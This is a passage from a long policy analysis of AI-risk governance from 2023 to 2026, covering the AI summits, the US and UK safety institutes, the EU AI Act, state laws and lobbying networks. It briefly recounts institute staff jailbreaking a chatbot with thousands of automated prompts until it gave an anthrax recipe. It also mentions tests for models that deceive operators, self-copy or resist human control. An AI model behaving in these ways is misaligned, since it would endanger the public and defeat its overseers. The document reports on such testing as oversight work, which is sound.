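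Inviting China was politically riskier than inviting any campaign group. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described the invitation as "a very big call" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, and presumed that Sunak had obtained American consent. Because of that risk, inviting China is better evidence that Sunak was serious than inviting a think tank.

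### What the guests discussed

The UK government's published programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set aside the first day for eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what to do about them. On the second day, Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met ministers from other countries. The government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the roundtables.

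| Roundtable on risks | Chair | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Models like GPT-4 make cyberattacks and weapons design slightly easier for unskilled attackers |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it openly |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but the evidence cannot rule it out for future ones |
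| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | AI threatens democracy, human rights and equality |

Grunewald counted three of these four, all but the one on society, as related to existential risk. He saw this as weak evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns, because an international meeting naturally takes up dangers that cross borders. The organisers had given much the same reason, writing that existing international processes and national governments could best deal with bias, misinformation and job losses. Grunewald's count is also generous, since an attack with an AI-designed virus could be terrible without threatening humanity's survival.

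The loss-of-control group went further than the senators had in May. Its summary raised the possibility of greater restrictions on some aspects of developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), "or potentially even a pause". But the British government published the summaries as chair of the summit and stated that they were not its policy. Ministers could therefore discuss a pause privately without having to defend one in public.

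The groups that discussed solutions were fairly demanding too. Donelan's group wanted better company safety policies within months, and agreed that such policies could not replace regulation. The scientists wanted off switches that nobody could remove, and thought developers should have to prove their models safe.

### The Declaration

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems of control. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the declaration.

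The United States and China both signed that sentence, which was a diplomatic achievement. The promises attached to it are much weaker, and a government could have done nothing without breaking a definite one. The governments resolved to cooperate, to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and to develop policies that could differ with "national circumstances". They would act "as appropriate". They set no rule for companies, no penalty and no deadline, and they created no body to check on progress.

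On the second day, a smaller group agreed to something more specific. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies backed testing new models before and after release. Governments planned to invest in their own ability to run such tests, "depending on their circumstances". Reuters reported that Sunak called this a "landmark agreement" among "like-minded" governments, and that China was not on the list. According to The Japan Times (2023), China's science ministry said the next day that its vice minister had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although he was missing from the official handshakes and group photograph. The UK was willing to have China endorse a general statement but did not treat it as a partner in testing.

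The participants agreed to return to the most restrictive ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France. According to the UK government, some wanted to put voluntary commitments on a legal footing in due course. Others suggested treating models as dangerous until someone proved them safe, or having governments test models early in training.

### Acceptance, or a host's choice?

Strategists had good reasons to read the invitations as acceptance. In March, a reader of Akash's post knew of no American policymaker who had discussed existential risk from AI. Eight months later, cabinet ministers from several continents spent a morning discussing loss of control with some of the people who had warned about it for years. Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI had helped run a workshop on what the summit should achieve. After the summit, he judged that it had met the goals outlined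 at the workshop, and pointed to the Declaration, the companies' published safety policies and China's presence.

But the British government may have chosen guests who suited its own aims. Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. The EU was well ahead with a general AI law, but the lead on frontier safety was still open, and Britain had Google DeepMind in London and a new government taskforce. Researchers who could explain the most extreme risks were useful to a government with that plan. On this reading, the government invited them because they served the plan and would stop inviting them if it dropped the plan.

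The groups left out thought the host had chosen a side. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) describes an open letter that more than 100 organisations and individuals sent to Sunak on 30 October. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote existential risks while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They also objected that companies building frontier AI were helping to shape the rules for it.

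The guest list partly supports the letter's criticism. It includes no trade union, although union confederations representing tens of millions of workers signed the letter. The UK government answered this kind of criticism by pointing to its consultations before the summit, and wrote that it had welcomed discussion of AI's "broadest possible impacts" in them. The guest list does include the Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute, and Cantwell-Corn named Mozilla and AI Now as supporters of the letter.

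Martin found no consensus among the attendees either. People alarmed about extinction disagreed politely but fundamentally with optimists such as LeCun and with a middle group, his own, who saw a series of separate and manageable security problems. He feared that governments would repeat a mistake from the early days of cybersecurity, when they prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and neglected the ordinary software flaws that criminals and spies later exploited. He wrote that world leaders would one day have to decide whether existential risk should be the central focus of policy, but that "Bletchley was not yet that moment".

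### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

If the invitations reflected a lasting change in what governments accepted, later hosts should have kept catastrophic risk near the centre of the agenda.

| Summit | Place of catastrophic risk | Safety groups and researchers | Who signed the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Main subject | Nine groups among 120 invited bodies | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
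| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Part of safety, one of three priorities | Bengio's interim report; the Future of Life Institute's president attended | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Part of trust, one of five themes | Present, but mostly at side events | About 60 countries, including China; the US and UK refused |
| AI Impact Summit, Delhi, February 2026 | Part of "Safe and Trusted AI", one of seven working groups | Present among thousands of participants | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China |

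The title of the second summit omitted "safety", though Sunak was still prime minister and co-chaired it. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists one ministerial session on safety and another on matters such as energy use, jobs and misinformation. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, complained in Seoul that attention was moving away from extinction, and he blamed industry lobbying.

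Yet the ministers wrote about catastrophic risk more precisely in Seoul than at Bletchley, so a summit's title is a poor guide to its contents. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by escaping human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

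China's missing signature is harder to interpret. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that China had joined that day's discussions, but did not explain why China was not among the signatories. Brazil and Ireland, like China, had signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed only in Seoul, so a missing name does not necessarily mean that a government objected to the text.

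The Paris summit did not complete the unfinished work on thresholds. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote investment in France. The closing statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. It covered the earlier work on safety in a few lines and set no shared thresholds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", the same words that unions and rights groups had used about Bletchley for the opposite reason.

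The two governments that refused to sign in Paris had different objections. Vance had come to warn against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Britain's refusal therefore doesn't prove that it had lost interest in dangerous models, and other countries may have signed without caring about them.

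India invited far more people and gave most of its agenda to development, access to computing power and economic growth. Stuart Russell was there to warn about extinction, but a place among thousands of participants is much weaker evidence of a host's priorities than one of the 150 places at Bletchley Park. The United States signed the declaration even though its delegation told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI. Broad agreement was easier because the declaration was voluntary and required very little of its signatories.

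These later meetings support the view that a host's aims largely decide the agenda. They also included many more participants from countries without a leading AI company, and those countries had good reason to care more about access to the technology than about controlling its most advanced forms. The wider membership, which the protesters of 2023 had asked for, caused some of the dilution of the agenda. No further summit in the series had met by early December 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027, but Burnham hopes to agree his compact that year through the G20 instead.

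### What outlasted the hosts

At Bletchley the governments agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it with advice from a panel of national representatives. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The first full edition of what became the International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, and the second came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. Each covers loss of control and AI-assisted weapons along with more familiar harms.

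The report continued through a change of government in Britain and three changes of host, but no part of the summit agenda did. It had a chair, a staff and a next edition to prepare, so it did not depend on each new host's enthusiasm. It also avoids recommending particular policies, so governments can support it more easily, but their support reveals less. Even so, the United States backed the first edition and declined to back the second.

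In Seoul, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, also agreed to publish frameworks before the Paris summit explaining how they would measure severe risks and which risks they would consider intolerable. According to the UK government, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

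Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had frameworks in place by the Paris summit, while Mistral and Zhipu.ai missed the deadline. Most companies that published a framework did so in the last few days before the deadline, which suggests that the date mattered to them even though the French hosts showed little interest in the subject. The promise had no legal force. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as a proposal that nobody has enacted. Each company also chooses its own thresholds, so it can raise them if it wants to release a risky model.

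## Which laws, offices and budgets that began in 2023 lasted?

The summit promises were not binding, but Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed two days before delegates met at Bletchley Park, did place duties on AI companies. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so the next president can cancel it without one.

### Reports on models above 10²⁶ operations

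The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register text (2023) defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples are models that help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception, which is close to what AI risk strategists feared most.

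Officials cannot tell whether a model will deceive people before anyone has trained it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department devised something better, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an operation being one step of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them if the cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in

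10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of a cluster's theoretical speed, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would more realistically take a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that number, so in October 2023 the rule mostly covered models that companies had not yet built.

Companies had to report their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The tests covered whether a model could help with biological weapons or copy itself. But companies did not need permission for anything, and could release a model even after reporting alarming results. Seven months after the pause letter, its signatories had part of what they had asked for, the tracking of large pools of computing power, but they did not have the pause.

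Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, described as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. Critics doubted that Congress had meant the law to cover chatbot test results. The White House told Congress at the time that a separate part of the order, on foreigners who rent American computers to train large models, rested on a national emergency over cyberattacks. Both legal bases let Biden act quickly and alone, but they also let his successor undo the rules.

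The Commerce Department proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never issued a final version. Repealing a final regulation would normally have required a new round of public notice and comment, whereas Donald Trump could cancel Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and revoked dozens of Biden's orders, most of them unrelated to AI. The 2024 Republican platform had specifically promised to repeal the AI order.

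The reporting rule had lasted less than 15 months. Two of the order's less prominent products lasted longer: federal agencies kept their chief AI officers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept its 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI available. Neither has much to do with catastrophic risk. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations later reappeared in state law.

### The British taskforce becomes an institute

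Sunak's government first announced its taskforce in March 2023, in a review of foreign and defence policy that came out the day before GPT-4. The plan therefore predated the pause letter, though the government announced the taskforce's £100 million in funding on 24 April, less than four weeks after the letter made the news. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* explained that the money would go into infrastructure and "public service procurement", and cited research suggesting that AI could triple national productivity growth. It also promised safety, mainly so that businesses and the public would trust the technology enough to use it.

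Over the next six months, the taskforce shifted its focus towards catastrophic risk. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, ministers told the UK Parliament. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the taskforce's safety research moved to a new AI Safety Institute in November, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the job of finding public-sector uses for AI. The alarm of 2023 therefore did more to redirect an existing budget than to create one.

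The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for testing: abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society such as bias, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. To assess loss of control, staff would check whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist human intervention. It also said that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe and was not responsible for release decisions. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

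Labour won the July 2024 election, and in February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse, including images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", which was not quite accurate, since bias had been part of one of its four original subjects. When Kyle (2025) explained the new name to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, his examples included chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud but not loss of control.

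The AI Security Institute says it still studies extreme risks, although the announcement might have suggested it had dropped them. Its research covers how reliably AI systems do what people intend, how to control systems that don't, and whether models can copy themselves or carry out their own AI research. The institute dropped bias from its work but kept loss of control, which is roughly the reverse of what critics of the Bletchley guest list would have wanted.

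The UK government also kept funding the institute. In November 2023 Sunak promised to fund its work for the rest of the decade, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Labour's 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported, even though one government's promises about the next one's budgets are usually unreliable. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. In October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

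Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the latest increase to security incidents that year involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, part of today's budget reflects the fears of 2026. Healey could act on those fears through an existing office that already had staff and test equipment. The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Accepting contributions that large may make it harder for the government to oppose the two companies.

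### What the British institute does

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes how four experts at a London institute tricked a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The institute had about 100 employees in May 2026 and had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it tested.

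Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Companies evidently find the institute's work useful, since they can fix the flaws its staff report.

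Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute have made financial sacrifices, which are easier to measure than a politician's sincerity. Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down offers worth millions of dollars from AI companies. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 people expected it to be valued at $900 billion. These sacrifices are evidence of the individuals' commitment, but much weaker evidence of what the government was willing to give up.

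The institute's main weakness is that it depends on the companies, which can refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic reportedly did with its latest model in September 2026. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, but the institute says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but not the details.

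In late November 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter before he warned of a tipping point. De Zoete had previously advised Sunak on AI, so the institute kept some of its people and its purpose through three prime ministers. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports one of the letter's main findings, that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster.

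### The American institute

Vice President Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. No statute established the institute, so the Trump administration could have closed it without asking Congress. Instead, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

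The focus changed more than it did in Britain. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Few people in 2023 would have recognised these as the priorities of a safety institute. But the centre also tests models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, which were among the original concerns.

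The centre's budget has always been small. Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for it for fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the year's total at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund, and estimated that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year.

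| | AI Security Institute (UK) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Taskforce of April 2023, institute from November | November 2023 |
| Renamed | February 2025, by a new government | June 2025, by a new government |
| Money per year | £66 million, about $88 million | $11 million in fiscal 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 |
| Main change of subject | Bias out, crime in | Adoption of American AI and competition with China |
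| Power to block a model | None | None |

The British institute therefore has about eight times as much money, though Britain's economy is much smaller. At $200,000 per employee, $11 million would pay for 55 people and leave nothing for computers.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the American figures for 2027. They are stronger evidence of commitment than their size suggests, because the administration proposed more than doubling one item while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. However, its stated reason was "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and the request commits no money unless Congress approves it.

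### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act before the alarm of 2023, and its original proposal contained no rules on general-purpose models. The proposal regulated AI by use, with strict duties for uses such as recruitment or medical devices, so a chatbot with many possible uses did not fit the scheme. National governments began adding wording on general-purpose AI in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the companies that build such models.

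These duties nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany both had young AI companies to protect. In December, negotiators agreed on a compromise with two levels of obligation.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build products on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these duties. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act's introductory text mentions weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems with keeping control. The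 Commission can fine a provider 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the rules |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |

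In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, including its duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and a week later it published a code of practice explaining how developers can comply. Loss of control is one of four risks that the code requires them to assess. Most leading American developers signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but companies that don't sign must still obey the act.

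In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules by up to 16 months for many high-risk uses and up to 12 months for AI inside regulated products. It did not propose changing the start date for general-purpose models. This is surprising, since the rules for those models were the act's newest and had met resistance from the EU's largest member states. One reason may be that the duties on general-purpose models had already started and companies had begun complying with them, while the duties on high-risk uses had not started and companies still lacked the technical standards they needed.

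### A threshold moves to California and New York

In February 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or very expensive damage.

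Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill, which was further than any comparable proposal got in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the biggest models, arguing that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous and that the law might give the public a "false sense of security". AI companies and several members of Congress had lobbied him to veto it. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for his next bill.

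That attempt became law as SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Like the vetoed bill, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it also counts later rounds of training. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, describe their tests when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The law protects employees who warn about such dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

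New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

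The number therefore outlasted the order that made it official, but it came to trigger fewer obligations, which may help explain why it lasted. SB 1047 would have exposed companies to auditors and lawsuits, while SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, mostly makes them publish what they do. That is still close to what Biden's order required, except that the public now sees much of the information and no president can cancel the duty to disclose it.

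After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws, Trump tried to override them by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, issued that December, directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws. The order did not itself displace any state laws. A president can act alone to revoke a predecessor's order but needs Congress or a court to defeat a state law.

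In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI chips and models that also used a computing-power threshold to decide which models it covered. But AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* now lists that rule as defunct.

### Washington's measures of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It opens with praise for his administration's cuts to regulation, then asks officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier outline had proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order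 expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

The new order differs greatly from Biden's, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that certain tasks in the two orders are similar.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | More than 10²⁶ operations, as a first measure | Those with advanced cyber abilities, by classified tests |
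| Who decides | Commerce Department | Director of the National Security Agency |
| What companies do | Report plans, security and test results | Offer early access if they choose |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Duty to take part | Yes | No |

Trump's officials replaced both the old threshold and the old list of dangers, which suggests they were not simply reviving Biden's policy under another name. Testing what a model can do is also a better answer to Newsom's objection, because a small model can be good at hacking. The more likely cause of the order was Mythos, which had alarmed people about AI hacking two months earlier. Yet the method for dealing with this new problem came partly from 2023. Officials in 2026 could look to three years of British experience with early access, and The New York Times reported in May that the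 vetting rules Washington was considering had some similarities to the British approach.

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

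This act was much more forceful than Biden's order, which had never stopped a company from offering a model. The events of 2023 contributed very little to it. Congress had given the department its modern export powers in 2018, and export controls on chips already existed in October 2022. The act also makes the government's next move harder for companies to predict than a statute would, since a statute would at least define the dangerous models and give companies a way to appeal.

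### Which acts were hard to undo?

| Act | Cost to those who took it | Binding force on companies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Little money; hostility from Republicans and some of the industry | Compulsory reports | Revoked January 2025 |
| UK taskforce and institute, 2023 | £100 million at first, now £66 million a year | None | Open, renamed, with more money |
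| US institute, 2023 | About $10 million a year | None | Open, renamed, with a changed remit |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, agreed 2023 | A dispute with three large member states; new regulators to pay | Compulsory, with large fines | In force |
| SB 1047, 2024 | A fight with AI companies | Would have been compulsory | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | A milder fight | Compulsory disclosure, with small fines | In force since January 2026 |
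| RAISE Act, 2025 | Similar | Compulsory disclosure and incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Little | None | In force |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models, 2026 | Confrontation with a leading company | Compulsory | Lifted after 19 days |

Laws were the hardest to undo. The number of people who must agree to cancel a measure predicts its survival better than how much it requires. A president could end the reporting rule alone, while repealing the EU's rules would take a proposal from the Commission and the consent of the Parliament and a large majority of national governments. The evidence is thin, because the EU could enforce its rules only from August 2026 and the state laws are even newer, but all of these laws have survived at least one serious attempt to delay or weaken them.

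The survival of the two institutes is harder to explain this way, since a minister could have closed either without a vote. Peters and Hogwood would point to their staff and budgets, which fits Britain well but fits the United States less well, where $10 million a year was hardly an obstacle to closure. Both institutes could also test models for hacking and weapons capabilities, which would matter even to a government that had never worried about extinction. Kyle and Lutnick each kept that work and renamed their institute.

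## What moved the politics of AI risk, and why did attention fall and return?

Strategists still disagree about what caused the burst of attention that produced the surviving laws and offices. If it was visible progress in AI, attention should return with each noticeable advance, whatever campaigners do, but if it was letters, lobbying and funded staff, attention depends on the campaigners' money and skill.

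### Better AI or better campaigning?

Barnett believed that new language models had prompted the reaction of 2023. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, another participant credited almost all of the change in Washington to more capable AI.

The order of events supports them. Hawking and Musk gave much the same warnings in 2014 and 2015, and governments did little. News coverage took off in early 2023 with products such as Bing's chatbot, before the pause letter. The letter came eight days after GPT-4 and used that model as the threshold for what laboratories should stop building. Sunak's government had announced its taskforce before the letter came out.

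Several of Barnett's readers drew the opposite lesson. One wrote that the summit and Biden's executive order had taken a huge amount of work, much of it by people in AI safety, and that they should now redouble their efforts. Another proposed testing whether governments regulate AI where worry about extinction has less influence. China was one such place. It regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in early 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to check their training data and test their models' outputs. The EU's AI Act also predates the alarm about extinction, so governments do regulate AI without a campaign about it.

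The same reader thought Biden's order was different, and that without the campaigners it would have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the same White House had produced a year earlier. ChatGPT's success can explain why officials wanted to do something about AI in 2023, but not why they asked companies whether a model could copy itself or evade human control through deception, since ChatGPT showed no sign of doing either. Most likely, progress in AI determined when politicians paid attention, and campaigners influenced which dangers they heard about.

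### Fellows in the Senate

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico on how campaigners reached politicians. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly finance, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. The three senators who ran the AI Insight Forums with Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

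Much of the money predates ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology before it opened in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. It set aside nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows in 2022, and late that year it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety. The network could not have been a response to the attention of 2023, but it was ready to use that attention, much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs prepare for a policy window.

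Bordelon also described an email of 19 April 2023 from Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a large research institute. Alstott attached a plan for licensing advanced AI that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Staff therefore already had a proposal when senators spoke favourably about licences with Altman four weeks later, although Altman had his own reasons to suggest licensing. In September Alstott testified about existential risk, and Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney introduced his bill on extreme risks the next year.

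Horizon's director said the programme pursued no particular policies and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also claimed to value ideological diversity. Heinrich's office said the senator made his own decisions, and Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. The article therefore gives stronger evidence that fellows had access to lawmakers than that they influenced policy.

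In the EA Forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, one participant accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage. But the same person thought there was a real problem behind Elmore's complaint that funders avoided public campaigns for a pause to protect their influence with AI companies.

Open Philanthropy cannot simply have outspent everyone, because the big technology companies had far more money. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, put federal lobbying spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022. That sum covers taxes, competition law and all their other concerns, so it is not a fair comparison with spending on an AI fellowship.

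Matsakis (2023) found in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, had sprung up in the preceding months. The two explanations are hard to separate after the spring of 2023 because better AI brought attention, which brought donors and recruits, who then produced more of the letters, polls and testimony that strategists counted as signals.

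### How many signals were there?

Barnett cited six kinds of evidence in November 2023, from the executive order to the press coverage. Together they are persuasive only if they are at least partly independent, because repeating evidence from a single source does not confirm it.

Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* equally reliable signals have a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain as much information as the following number of independent signals:

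*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With six signals and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the result is 6 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.7. Adding more signals of the same kind helps little, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 2. Nobody has measured the correlation between the signals of 2023, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

The movement had also helped produce some of the evidence it cited. That evidence still has some value, because campaigners who write a statement don't control whether a prime minister quotes it.

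| Signal in 2023 | What people in the movement supplied | What they did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | Wording, invitations and publicity | Whether Hinton, Bengio and company heads would sign |
| Speeches by von der Leyen and Sunak | The sentence that both leaders quoted | The decision to quote it |
| AI Policy Institute's poll | The questions and the choice of headline figures | The answers, which YouGov collected |
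| YouGov's poll on a pause | The letter that the question described | The questions and the answers |
| Romney's reaction to testimony | A witness from RAND, which had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring | The reaction |
| Monmouth University's poll | Nothing directly | The questions and the answers |

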